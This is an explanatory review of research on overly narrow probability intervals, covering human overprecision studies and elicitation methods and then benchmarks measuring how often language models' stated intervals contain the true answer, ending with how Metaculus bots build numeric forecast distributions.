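People who know a quantity well can still give intervals that are too narrow. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey surveyed American finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, every quarter from 2001 to 2011. The executives gave their expected return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year, a low value with "a 1-in-10 chance the actual return will be less than" it, and a high value with a 1-in-10 chance of the actual return being greater. The low and high values form an 80% interval, but the actual return fell inside it in only 36.3% of 13,346 forecasts. The intervals were 14.5 percentage points wide on average, while the 10th and 90th percentiles of past returns were 42.2 points apart.

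The 13,346 forecasts are not independent. Everyone surveyed in the same quarter was forecasting the same return, and returns for neighbouring quarters overlap, so the evidence comes from about a decade of market history. A single crash can make hundreds of intervals miss. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) reports that none of the 280 executives surveyed in early 2008 gave an interval that contained the following year's return.

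Bad luck is still an unlikely explanation. Even in the least volatile quarters, coverage was only 59%. When Boutros and colleagues extended the survey to 2017, coverage in the new data was lower still, at 24.0%. The executives' average forecast matched the average return of 5.0%, but their stated distributions implied a standard deviation of 5.5%, less than a third of the actual 17.1%.

The executives also learned slowly. After a miss, they widened their next interval by only 2 percentage points on average. They widened it by 3 points after the first miss, but by the ninth they no longer widened it at all. Boutros and colleagues think this fits Bayesian learning by people who start out too sure of how volatile the market is, since strong beliefs change little with each new observation.

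### Judging an interval instead of producing one

A researcher can give people a probability and ask for an interval ("Between which two numbers are you 90% sure it lies?"), or give them an interval and ask for its probability ("How likely is it to be between 30 and 55?"). If people already had a distribution in mind, their answers to both questions would be consistent with it.

They often don't. Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards gave students 20 unknown quantities in one of five formats, with seven to nine students per format. In the fixed-value formats, the students answered five questions about each quantity, such as how likely it was that Canada had more than 25 million people in 1973. Lichtenstein and colleagues report these results:

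| What the students gave | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 98% intervals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values for stated probabilities | 42% | 66% |
| Values for stated odds | 53% | 76% |
| Probabilities for stated values | 57% | 95% |
| Odds for stated values | 47% | 95% |
| Odds for stated values, on a logarithmic scale | 31% | 80% |

The groups were tiny, and fixed values hint at the answer. A student who has no idea how many people live in Canada learns from the question that 25 million is a sensible number to ask about, and five such numbers suggest a whole range.

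Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson found the same contrast in 1999 and called it format dependence. People were fairly realistic when judging whether a statement about a quantity was true, but extremely overconfident when producing intervals. But the judgments concerned a single threshold, such as whether Burma has more than 75 million inhabitants, while an interval has two ends. In *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) removed this difference by having one group judge the intervals that another group had produced.

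Twenty students produced intervals for the populations of randomly chosen countries. They gave the smallest interval within which they were 50%, 75% or 100% certain that the population fell, with 40 intervals per level. Another twenty students judged the probability, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten, that a country's population lay within one of those same intervals. Their average probability exceeded the share of intervals that contained the true population by about 10 percentage points, which was significantly less overconfidence than the first group showed. When the second group later produced their own intervals, they became about as overconfident as the first.

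Information leaking from the question can't easily explain this result. Seeing another student's interval might well sway a judge, but that would make the interval more believable and the judge more overconfident. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, report two further experiments in which judging the same intervals almost eliminated the bias.

People also doubt their own intervals. In *When 90% Confidence Intervals Are 50% Certain* (2005), Teigen and Jørgensen asked people for 90% intervals and then for the probability that these contained the answer. The stated probability could be 50% or less, and the intervals contained the answer even less often than that. So respondents may not have the confidence in an interval that the instructions requested. People also gave intervals of much the same width whether they were asked for high or low confidence.

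### Four-step questions, separate bounds and bins

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues used a four-step method in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010). They asked experts for a realistic lowest value, a realistic highest value and a best guess, without naming a confidence level, and then asked how confident they were that the interval contained the truth. In three studies of experts in public health and ecology, overconfidence averaged about 12 percentage points, which means an 80% interval would contain the truth about 68% of the time.

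With this format, the researcher has to convert the answer to a standard confidence level. Suppose an airport expert gives 33 to 48 million passengers and is 60% confident. If the distribution is normal, the standard deviation is about 8.9 million and the 90% interval runs from roughly 26 to 55 million. The expert never stated those endpoints, and they depend on the assumed shape.

It may not matter much whether people give their best judgment before or after their interval. In *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, some people gave their best judgment before a lower bound, an upper bound and a confidence rating, and others gave it afterwards. The order made no difference to the calibration of the intervals.

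Another remedy is to ask for each end of the interval separately. Soll and Klayman (2004) asked for a number that the truth had a 90% chance of being above, and then for one that it had a 90% chance of being below. In a variant, they also asked for a middle estimate. Separate questions modestly reduced overprecision compared with asking for an 80% range. The finance executives were asked nearly the same set of questions, one for each tail and one for the expected return, and their intervals still contained barely a third of the outcomes.

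A more thorough approach is to make people consider every possible value. In the Subjective Probability Interval Estimates method, or SPIES, the question divides the entire range into bins and the respondent gives each one a probability. For the airport, an answer might be:

| Millions of passengers | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Under 30 | 5% |
| 30 to 35 | 15% |
| 35 to 40 | 30% |
| 40 to 45 | 25% |
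| 45 to 50 | 13% |
| 50 to 55 | 7% |
| Over 55 | 5% |

The researcher then works out an interval from the bins. Here the outer bins hold 5% each, so the central 90% interval is 30 to 55 million, though the respondent never had to name an extreme value.

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, found that SPIES significantly reduced overprecision in three experiments. In his dissertation, Haran writes that it sometimes eliminated the bias, whereas conventional 90% intervals typically contain the answer about half the time. However, the width of a SPIES interval may reflect the bins rather than the respondent's judgment. Someone who knew nothing and spread the probability evenly would get a wide interval, and its width would depend on where the researcher placed the outer bins. Haran and colleagues report that the method's advantage held across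 different ranges, which makes this less of a concern, though a range that excluded the true answer would still be a problem.

### Three explanations

The oldest explanation is anchoring: someone who first thinks of 40 million passengers, for example, adjusts up and down from that figure and stops too soon. If so, stating a central value first should make the intervals narrower. But Selvidge, whose study Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, found the opposite. People who gave the three middle quantiles before the extremes missed 8% of true values with their 98% intervals, while those who began with the extremes missed 16%. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* reports no order effect, which also counts against anchoring. People could still be anchoring if they think of a best guess whether or not anyone asks for it, since the order of the questions then wouldn't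 matter, but that would make the theory harder to test.

The naive sampling account of Hansson and colleagues explains more. On this account, someone who doesn't know the population of Burma recalls a few other Asian countries and treats them as representative of all of Asia. The person recalls these countries correctly but ignores how little can be learned from a small sample about the spread of the whole.

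Suppose someone recalls *n* countries and gives the smallest and largest populations as a 100% interval. If Burma is a typical member of the group, it is equally likely to have any rank among the *n* + 1 countries. It falls inside the interval for all ranks except the lowest and highest, so the coverage is

$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

With three countries this is 50%, which agrees with the simulation by Hansson and colleagues, and with four it is 60%. Narrower intervals also contain too few true values. In the same simulation, a 50% interval based on four remembered countries contains only about 34% of them, partly because small samples tend to be less spread out than the population and partly because their centre is often in the wrong place.

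People can instead be given an interval, such as 25 to 60 million, and asked how likely it is to contain a country's population. If one of the four countries they remember falls in that range, the naive answer is 25%. This estimate is crude but has little bias, because a sample proportion is right on average. The same naivety therefore causes severe overconfidence when people produce their own intervals but almost none when they judge a given one.

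A sample of four implies coverage of 34% for 50% intervals and about 60% for 98% intervals. This is surprisingly close to the 33% and 61% that Alpert and Raiffa found for the same intervals in two business-school groups before training them. The match is limited evidence, because the sample size can be chosen to fit the data and it is hard to say which four quantities a student would recall when asked about eggs.

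Two results are difficult for the account to explain. Brown's participants were badly overprecise even with a large sample on the page in front of them. Hansson and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between formats disappears if the judge recalls exactly the same examples as the producer, and they suggest that some overlap explains why their judges were still 10 points overconfident. Someone judging their own interval seems especially likely to recall the same examples, yet the people in Teigen and Jørgensen's experiments were much less than 90% confident in theirs. SPIES raises a similar puzzle, since four remembered examples would leave most of the bins empty. Both findings fit the account if each new question prompts a fresh search of memory, but that is an extra assumption.

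A third explanation is that people give narrow intervals because they want to be informative. Yaniv and Foster argue in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995) that people weigh accuracy against usefulness when they choose how precise an estimate to give. Recipients often prefer a narrow range that just misses the truth to a wide one that contains it.

This preference can be reasonable. Suppose one adviser predicts 50 to 55 million airport passengers, another predicts 30 to 80 million, and the airport reports 58 million. The narrow interval has the better interval score if both are 50% intervals (17 against 50), but the worse score if both are 90% intervals (65 against 50). The scores are equal at a nominal level of about 87%. People who choose the width that feels most helpful may therefore be giving reasonable intervals for a level well below the one requested.

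The wish to be informative explains why people doubt their own 90% intervals, and why judging an interval, which requires no trade-off, gives better results. It explains betting less well. In a study by Pitz, described by Lichtenstein and colleagues, people divided the possible values of a quantity into three parts they judged equally likely, and a few days later chose among bets on those parts. A bettor has no one to inform, so should be indifferent between the parts, or favour the outer ones after realising that the middle was too narrow. The participants strongly preferred the middle. There were only six of them, but their choices suggest that some of the overprecision is in people's beliefs as well as in how they report them.

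The three explanations are compatible. Because the bias depends on how the question is asked, overly narrow beliefs alone can't account for all of it. Naive sampling gives the most exact predictions, and several of them are correct. Brown's result is the best reason to think that something else also contributes.

### Do people misunderstand the question?

Interval tasks may measure how people interpret "90%" more than overconfidence. Alpert and Raiffa got about the same coverage from students who gave 98% intervals, 99.8% intervals and the most extreme values possible. If people give a similar interval whatever level they are asked for, and it contains the truth half the time, they will look overconfident when asked for 90% intervals and underconfident when asked for 30% intervals. The researcher's choice of level would then determine both the size and the direction of the apparent bias.

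The objection has some force for extreme levels, but the students in Hansson and colleagues' experiment gave wider intervals as the level rose from 50% to 100%. This may be because they answered at all three levels and could see the contrast, whereas Alpert and Raiffa gave different extreme levels to different people. People seem to know that a 100% interval should be wider than a 50% one, but to lack a good sense of how wide either should be.

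The objection also doesn't explain why ordinary 50% intervals contain only a third of the true values. Half is an easy probability to understand, and the business students had studied the subject. The executives' survey used no technical language and described probabilities as 1-in-10 chances.

In *Capturing Richer Information*, Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell (2020) had participants mark intervals on a scale by drawing an ellipse. Sometimes the interval represented a real range of values, like the numbers on the faces of a die, and sometimes it represented uncertainty about a single answer. Intervals for real ranges were well calibrated, but intervals for uncertainty were too narrow, so the problem lies in expressing uncertainty rather than in using intervals.

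### What formal expert elicitation does

In structured interviews with experts, the interviewer must choose whether to fix the probabilities or the values, and research doesn't clearly favour either. Several studies favour fixed values, but Murphy and Winkler's forecasters were better calibrated with fixed probabilities. For *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight experts about the flow of steel through the US economy. They also describe the evidence as conflicting, but recommend fixed values where possible because people find them easier. This works well for a share, which must be between 0 and 1. For a quantity with no natural upper limit, they suggest having the expert name a limit first or asking for quantiles.

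The bisection method is a common way to get quantiles without using the word "quantile". The interviewer asks the expert for a value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below, say 40 million passengers. The expert then supposes that the truth is below 40 million and splits that range into two equally likely parts, perhaps at 36 million, and does the same for the range above 40 million, perhaps at 45 million. The three values are the median and the two quartiles. Each step requires only a judgment of equal chances, but an error in the median carries over to the quartiles.

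The tertile method asks for two values that divide the range into three equally likely parts, which avoids asking for a central value. Barclay and Peterson tried it on 70 students at the US Defense Intelligence School. The middle third contained 29% of the true answers, close to the ideal 33%. The same students also gave the most likely value and, on each side of it, a value half as likely. For most distributions, about 75% of the probability lies between those two points, but only 39% of the true answers did. The tertile method does not always work this well. When Pitz asked 19 people about the populations of countries, the middle third contained only 16% of the true values. In another of his experiments, about the ages of famous people, it contained 47%, so those intervals were too wide.

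If the bias is predictable, the interviewer could also correct for it. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) proposes making an intuitive interval and then widening it. If an intuitive 50% interval has only 33% coverage, it needs to be about 1.5 times as wide, because in a normal distribution an interval with 33% coverage extends 0.43 standard deviations either side of the centre and one with 50% coverage extends 0.67. By the same calculation, the 98% intervals of Alpert and Raiffa's students, which had 61% coverage, needed to be about 2.7 times as wide (2.33 standard deviations instead of 0.86). Applying the factor of 1.5 to every interval would therefore leave the tails too short.

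A factor estimated from other people may also be wrong for a particular expert or question. Lichtenstein and colleagues quote the statistician Leonard Savage's warning that experts who suspect someone is adjusting their answers may start adjusting them in advance.

Another safeguard is to test the experts with seed questions, whose answers the interviewer knows or can look up. For example, a steel expert might estimate the share of American pig iron consumed in Indiana. Dong and colleagues describe Cooke's method, which weights each expert in proportion to a calibration score times an information score. The information score is higher for distributions that are further from uniform, so vague answers get less weight.

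The expert gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which create four bins that should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate from those shares at least as much by chance. Suppose that over ten seed questions, the first expert has 1, 4, 4 and 1 true values in the four bins, and the second has 3, 2, 2 and 3. With the usual chi-squared approximation, the first gets a calibration score of about 0.83 and the second about 0.002. The second expert will get a higher information score for giving narrower distributions, but almost certainly not one 400 times as high, and so will have almost no influence.

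The weights do not widen anyone's distribution, so they are of limited use if every expert is overprecise. A weighted average of the distributions is somewhat safer, because it includes every value that any expert with a positive weight considers possible. But if overprecise experts all share the same best guess, their average will be too narrow too.

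## How often does the truth fall inside the intervals that models state?

Language models, like people, usually state intervals that are too narrow, but the degree varies widely. In three studies published between October 2025 and April 2026, the truth fell inside as many as 79% of 90% intervals and as few as 9% of 95% intervals.

For QuantSightBench, Qin and Andriushchenko turned news articles into 1,000 questions with numerical answers. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the knowledge cutoffs of all 11 models tested. In the main setting, a model could search about 320,000 news articles before giving a lower bound, a median and an upper bound. Coverage of the nominal 90% intervals ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok 4 reached 76.4%, GPT-5.4 75.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 73.6%. Newer models generally did better than older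 ones from the same company.

Those figures may overstate how well the models forecast. Qin and Andriushchenko tried to filter out questions that needed only recall, but one of their three printed examples is about how many people died in the Air India crash of June 2025. Another is about how much climate finance rich countries have pledged to provide each year by 2035, which governments settled in November 2024. A model with a search tool could look up both answers.

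Hobor and colleagues asked models about existing population statistics instead of future events. They took 100 questions each from a personality survey, an American health survey, international health statistics and Glassdoor's data on jobs and salaries. They computed the answers from raw data so that a model could not simply repeat a published figure. The 95% intervals stated by 11 models contained 9% to 44% of the answers, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Overall coverage was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

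The oldest of the three studies, *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), used Fermi questions, which ask for an order of magnitude, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). Its benchmark, FermiEval, used 500 test questions from a school science competition, and models gave two whole-number powers of ten as bounds for each answer. The study mainly tested small, cheap models that newer ones have since replaced, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. On average, the intervals that should have contained the true answer 99% of the time contained it about 65% of the time.

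### Results for newer models

Some newer models state intervals that contain the truth at close to the nominal rate. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the public plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to forecast results that came out after each model's reported cutoff. The full sample has 1,459 effects from 36 papers. The models stated 80% intervals, bounded by the 10th and 90th percentiles. Coverage was between 74.7% and 82.9% for five of the models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Only GPT-5.1's intervals were clearly too narrow, with 65.3% coverage. GPT-6 Astra's result is based on only 21 papers, so the model could still be moderately miscalibrated.

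Other recent studies found much lower coverage. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked DeepSeek V4 to forecast how a planned change to a machine learning experiment would alter its result. Across 24 prediction tasks, the model's 80% intervals contained 51.4% of the outcomes when it saw only a description of the experiment. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) asked 12 agents (models that can write and run code), including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, to estimate causal effects from synthetic datasets. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect 39% of the time overall.

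These studies use different nominal levels, so the last column of the table puts the shortfalls on a common scale. Like the correction for Alpert and Raiffa's students, it gives the factor by which the intervals would have to widen to reach their nominal level if errors followed a bell curve. For example, GPT-5.4's intervals on the news questions would have to be 1.4 times as wide.

| Study | Questions | Nominal level | Coverage | Widening factor |
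| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vivalt | Results of economics studies | 80% | 65.3 to 82.9% | 0.9 to 1.4 |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | News events | 90% | 61.5 to 79.1% | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| Ning and colleagues | Machine learning experiments | 80% | 51.4% | 1.8 |
| Epstein and colleagues | Powers of ten | 99% | 65% | 2.8 |
| Leban and colleagues | Causal effects in synthetic data | 95% | 39% | 3.8 |
| Hobor and colleagues | Population statistics | 95% | 9 to 44% | 3.4 to 17 |

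The factors are rough, because real errors often have longer tails than a bell curve. When Hobor and colleagues corrected their intervals afterwards, they typically had to make them 4 to 10 times as wide. (They say 2 to 5 times, but their formula adds that multiple of the full width on each side of the estimate.)

### Why do the shortfalls differ so much?

Better models explain only part of the difference, because the same model can do well on one set of questions and badly on another. Claude Opus 4.6's 90% intervals contained only 73.6% of the news answers, but its 80% intervals contained at least 74.7% of the answers on the economics studies, which is close to the target. GPT-5.1 fell short on both, with 74.6% on the news questions and 65.3% on the economics studies.

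The economics studies may be easier in one respect, because a reported effect differs from the true effect through sampling error, and a model can estimate the size of that error from the planned number of participants. For the papers with known standard errors, Vivalt subtracts the sampling variance from the models' squared errors. This lowers GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error from 0.0236 to 0.0145, so sampling error accounts for almost two fifths of the original error. A question about next year's silver deficit has no comparable component of error that a model could calculate.

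Coverage also depends on accuracy. In the study of population statistics, Claude Opus 4.5's median error was about 23% of the true value and Claude Haiku 4.5's was about 91%, so Haiku would have needed far wider intervals to reach the same coverage. Some of these errors look too large to come from lack of knowledge alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error was between 80% and 89%, about twice that of the older GPT-4.1. One possible reason is that models confused units, since a model that answers 0.2 when the true value is 20% is off by 99%.

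### Did the models report a survey's margin of error?

Asking for "a 95% confidence interval" may also have led models to give a survey's margin of error for the population statistics. Hobor and colleagues did not test this, but their results allow a rough check.

Suppose that every question concerned a share of 20%, and that every model gave the 3.5-point margin of error of a survey of 500 people. Suppose also that each model's errors followed a bell curve with the median error that Hobor and colleagues report. The margin would then contain the truth about as often as the models' actual intervals did:

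| Model | Coverage of a 3.5-point margin | Actual coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 20.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 9.5% |

The match is surprisingly close for such crude assumptions. It suggests that the models' intervals were about as wide as a survey's margin of error, and that weaker models' intervals were no wider despite their larger errors. But it doesn't show why, because a model that always added and subtracted 18% of its estimate, without reference to surveys, would produce the same figures.

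Evidence from the other studies is mixed. Vivalt explicitly asked models for both uncertainty about the effect and sampling variability, and most of the resulting intervals had about the right coverage. That would be expected if wording mattered, but the questions were also very different. Renda and colleagues told models to describe uncertainty about the population figure itself, and still found them overconfident. The survey reading is therefore an inference, and the shortfall on the news questions suggests that it could explain only part of the problem. A direct test would give the same model the same questions with both wordings.

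A related mistake probably affected the data-analysis agents. Leban and colleagues often replaced important variables with noisy measurements, so the estimated effect could depend heavily on how an agent adjusted for the noise. In one dataset with a true effect of 0.42, different methods gave estimates from 0.11 to 0.82. Claude Opus 4.8 got about 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in three runs. The standard error from any one method measures sampling error but not the uncertainty about which method is right.

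### Large numbers, search and reasoning effort

Models' intervals missed large numbers more often than small ones. In QuantSightBench, most models' 90% intervals contained more than 80% of true answers between 1 and 10. For answers above 100,000, most contained less than 65% and several less than 50%. Grouping questions by the true answer exaggerates the decline somewhat. Questions with surprisingly high answers are more likely to fall in the top group, so even a calibrated forecaster would miss more often there. This effect is unlikely to explain a drop of 15 points or more.

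Search had surprisingly little effect on the stronger models. Qin and Andriushchenko also ran the questions without a search tool, either alone or with background text. Background text generally helped, and search helped further, but mainly for weaker models with public weights, such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. GPT-5.1's intervals contained 74.6% of the true answers with search and between 76.0% and 78.4% with background text alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did slightly worse with search.

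Coverage was lower when models searched more, falling from about 86% after one round of searching to 65% after five. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute this to the difficulty of the questions, since a model keeps searching when it can't find an answer. This seems right, and it fits the suspicion that some of the answers were easy to look up.

In a trial by Hobor and colleagues with only 25 questions per dataset, web search made the central estimates worse overall. It raised the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%, while GPT-5.2 may have improved. The trial measured errors instead of coverage. The exact statistics were not published anywhere, so searches may have returned figures for a different group or definition.

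Longer reasoning helped on the news questions but not on the population statistics. These are the coverage figures for nominal 90% intervals on the news questions with background text:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | – | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |

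On the population statistics, greater effort made intervals wider relative to the estimates, but coverage did not change significantly. A model can reason about a forecast by considering past trends and what might disrupt them, but it may have little to reason about if it doesn't know how many Americans have some health condition.

The comparison is also imperfect because models did not answer the same questions at every effort setting. DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no valid answer to 88.8% of the population questions at low effort because it used up its token allowance before replying. Its median error at that setting was 5.9%, compared with about 25% at higher settings, presumably because the few questions it answered were easy.

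### Does the nominal level matter?

Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. All three models widened their intervals at higher levels, but not enough, so coverage fell further below the nominal level. The log interval score improved for two of them, but this is hard to interpret because the penalty for a miss depends on the nominal level.

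When the prompt didn't specify the 90% level, GPT-5.4's coverage dropped from 75.3% to 68.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%. Coverage of 68% isn't a failure if the prompt doesn't ask for a particular level. It is more worrying that coverage rose so little when the prompt did ask for 90%. If errors followed a bell curve, GPT-5.4 would have had to make its default intervals about 1.65 times as wide to reach 90%, but the coverage it gained corresponds to a factor of about 1.16.

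The small models' coverage in FermiEval barely changed with the nominal level. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% at a nominal level of 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. The other models' coverage was also roughly flat.

### The perception-tunnel hypothesis

Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation for flat coverage that they call a perception tunnel. Suppose a model's information supports some distribution *F* for the answer. On each call, the model uses only a random slice of *F*, containing a share *β* of the probability, and treats that slice as the whole distribution. If *β* is 0.65, one call might use the slice between the 10th and 75th percentiles, and the next might use the slice between the 30th and 95th.

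The expected coverage follows directly. Let *I* be the level at which the slice starts, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 − *β*. To give an interval with a nominal level of 1 − *α*, the model states the *α*/2 and 1 − *α*/2 quantiles of the slice. In the full distribution, these bounds are at the levels

$$F(L)=I+\beta\,\frac{\alpha}{2},\qquad F(U)=I+\beta\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big).$$

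The probability between them is

$$F(U)-F(L)=\beta(1-\alpha).$$

The starting point *I* cancels out. So if the truth really does follow *F*, a nominal 90% interval has a coverage of 0.9*β*, and coverage can never rise above *β*, however high the nominal level. A value of about 0.65 fits GPT-4o-mini best:

| Nominal level | Observed coverage | *β*(1 − *α*) with *β* = 0.65 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 63% | 58.5% |
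| 95% | 59% | 61.8% |
| 99% | 64% | 64.4% |

The formula fits the data decently, but this is weak evidence for it because a constant coverage of 62% fits at least as well. The formula implies that coverage should rise by about 6 percentage points between the 90% and 99% intervals, but observed coverage rose by 1. With 500 questions, each observed figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the data can't rule the formula out.

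Lower nominal levels would test the formula better. If *β* is 0.65, a 50% interval should cover 32.5% of answers, but a model whose intervals didn't depend on the requested level would still cover about 62%. Before training, Alpert and Raiffa's business students gave 50% intervals that covered 33% of answers and 98% intervals that covered 61%, which would put their *β* at 0.66 and 0.62. The students' intervals therefore follow the formula about as well as GPT-4o-mini's do.

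If the hypothesis is correct, there is a way to recover the full distribution without knowing *β*. Someone could ask the same question many times and collect the lower bounds. Since *I* is uniform, *F*(*L*) is uniform too, between *βα*/2 and 1 − *β* + *βα*/2. The *α*/2 quantile of that range is

$$\frac{\beta\alpha}{2}+\frac{\alpha}{2}(1-\beta)=\frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

For 90% intervals, this means the 5th percentile of the lower bounds estimates the 5th percentile of *F*. With *β* at 0.65, the lower bounds would scatter between the 3.25th and 38.25th percentiles of *F*. The point 5% of the way through that 35-point range is 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5. By the same argument, the 95th percentile of the upper bounds estimates the 95th percentile of *F*. The medians of the lower and upper bounds would be at about the 21st and 79th percentiles of *F*, so an interval between them would still have only 58.5%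 coverage.

Epstein and colleagues prove this result but don't test it experimentally. The proof depends on the bounds varying between calls as the hypothesis describes. If a model gave the same narrow interval every time, the quantiles of its repeated bounds would be that same interval. Vivalt offers slight evidence for the hypothesis. When she repeated identical requests, GPT-5.1's central forecasts correlated at 0.90 between runs, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for the other models. GPT-5.1 was also the only model with clearly low coverage. But this is a single model, and its bounds may not vary as its central forecasts do.

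### Other reasons for flat coverage

The simplest alternative explanation is that the models gave intervals of a habitual width and ignored the confidence level in the prompt. Alpert and Raiffa's students behaved similarly when different groups gave 98% and 99.8% intervals.

FermiEval accepts only whole powers of ten, so rounding could keep coverage flat even if a model did adjust its intervals to the requested confidence level. Suppose a model's distribution is a bell curve centred on 10⁶, with a standard deviation of half a power of ten. Its 90% interval is 10^5.2 to 10^6.8, and its 99% interval is 10^4.7 to 10^7.3. After rounding, both become 10⁵ to 10⁷. Rounding would not explain why coverage was so low.

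A third possibility is that many of the central estimates were so far off that a slightly wider interval made no difference. GPT-4o-mini's average interval score at 90% was 27.9, measured in powers of ten. If its intervals were on average two powers of ten wide, the other 25.9 came from penalties, which add 20 for each power of ten between the truth and the interval. Since the truth fell outside the interval on 37% of questions, the average miss would be about 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000, although a few extreme questions may have raised this average. The prompt limited replies to fewer than 256 tokens, which left little room to catch an arithmetic mistake.

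Some of the competition's answers may also be wrong, but this is unlikely to be the main reason for the misses. Intervals that Epstein and colleagues built from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities covered up to 90% of the same answers, so wider intervals could have contained most of the missed answers.

### Too narrow, or in the wrong place?

Coverage alone can't distinguish an interval that is too narrow from one that is centred in the wrong place. Suppose an airport handles 58 million passengers. An interval of 54 to 57 million has a good centre and only needed to be a little wider. An interval of 20 to 35 million is much wider but still misses, because its central estimate is poor. The second forecaster should also have given a wider interval, to reflect how little they knew, but needs better information to correct the central estimate.

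Leban and colleagues found that in about 72% of cases where their agents' intervals missed the true effect, the point estimate was within 25% of it, so the interval was too narrow. In most of the other misses, the estimate was further off. GPT-6 Astra was best at deciding which effects the data could identify, but its intervals were weaker than its point estimates.

On the health survey questions, the main problem was often that the intervals were centred too far from the true value. Hobor and colleagues found that the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. An interval around an estimate of 18.0% would have to extend at least 22 points upwards to include a true value of 40.3%, far more than a survey's margin of error.

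Widening intervals doesn't make them contain the truth more often if the extra width is in the wrong place. When Ning and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 a written explanation of why the planned change should affect the result, its 80% intervals became 21% wider, but they contained the true value 49.3% of the time, slightly less than the 51.4% without the explanation. Its point forecasts also had somewhat larger average errors, though the difference could be due to chance.

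A forecaster with some awareness of what it doesn't know should at least give wider intervals on harder questions. Qin and Andriushchenko report that all of their models did so, but this is hard to judge because they divided both the width of the interval and the error of its midpoint by the true value. If the answer to the airport question were 50, the interval of 30 to 55 would have a relative width of 0.5 and a relative error of 0.15. If the answer were 5, those figures would be 5 and 7.5. The two measures therefore rise together even for a forecaster who always gives the same interval.

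Vivalt avoids this problem by measuring widths and errors in standard deviations of the outcome, and still finds that wider intervals generally went with larger errors.

The interval scores on the news questions suggest that some misses were enormous. GPT-5.4 had an average log interval score of 7.3. If its intervals typically spanned a factor of ten, their width would contribute only 2.3, and penalties for misses would contribute the other 5. A few unit mistakes could account for those penalties. Answering in millions when the answer should be in single units makes the bounds too low by a factor of a million, which adds about 276 to the score for that question. Eighteen such mistakes in 1,000 questions would add the full 5 to the average score but lower coverage by less than 2 percentage points. Such mistakes would also help explain why the scores were worst for very large numbers, and no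 reasonable widening of the intervals would fix them.

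## What do models report when asked for quantiles or for probabilities at fixed values?

A 90% interval gives only two points on the CDF. To get more, a researcher can fix the probabilities and ask for values ("There is a 10% chance of fewer than how many passengers?"), or fix the values and ask for probabilities ("What is the chance of more than 50 million passengers?").

Asked for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of traffic, the airport forecaster answers 30, 36, 40, 45 and 55 million. Asked for the chance that traffic will exceed fixed values of 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 and 55 million, the same forecaster might answer 95, 80, 50, 25, 12 and 5%. The two sets of answers describe nearly the same curve. Asking for the probability of each bin is a version of the fixed-value question, because a bin's probability is the difference between the answers at its two edges.

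When asked for quantiles, a model can give values anywhere, but it can also get the units wrong. Asking for probabilities at fixed values settles the units, but those values hint at the answer, and the responses reveal little about the model's uncertainty if the values are all far from its estimate. For example, a model whose estimate is 70 million passengers would answer "almost certain" to all six questions above.

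Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for AI systems, has used both kinds of question. Its 2024 tournaments had only yes-or-no questions, some of them converted from numeric questions. In the first quarter of 2025 it added numeric questions, which require a bot (a program that uses one or more language models to forecast) to submit a whole distribution.

### From a few percentiles to a whole curve

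Each numeric question on Metaculus has a range, say 20 to 80 million passengers. For a continuous quantity, Metaculus requires the CDF at 201 evenly spaced points, which would be 0.3 million apart here. Bots typically ask the model for a few percentiles, such as the 10th, 20th, 40th, 60th, 80th and 90th, and compute the 201 CDF values from them with ordinary code.

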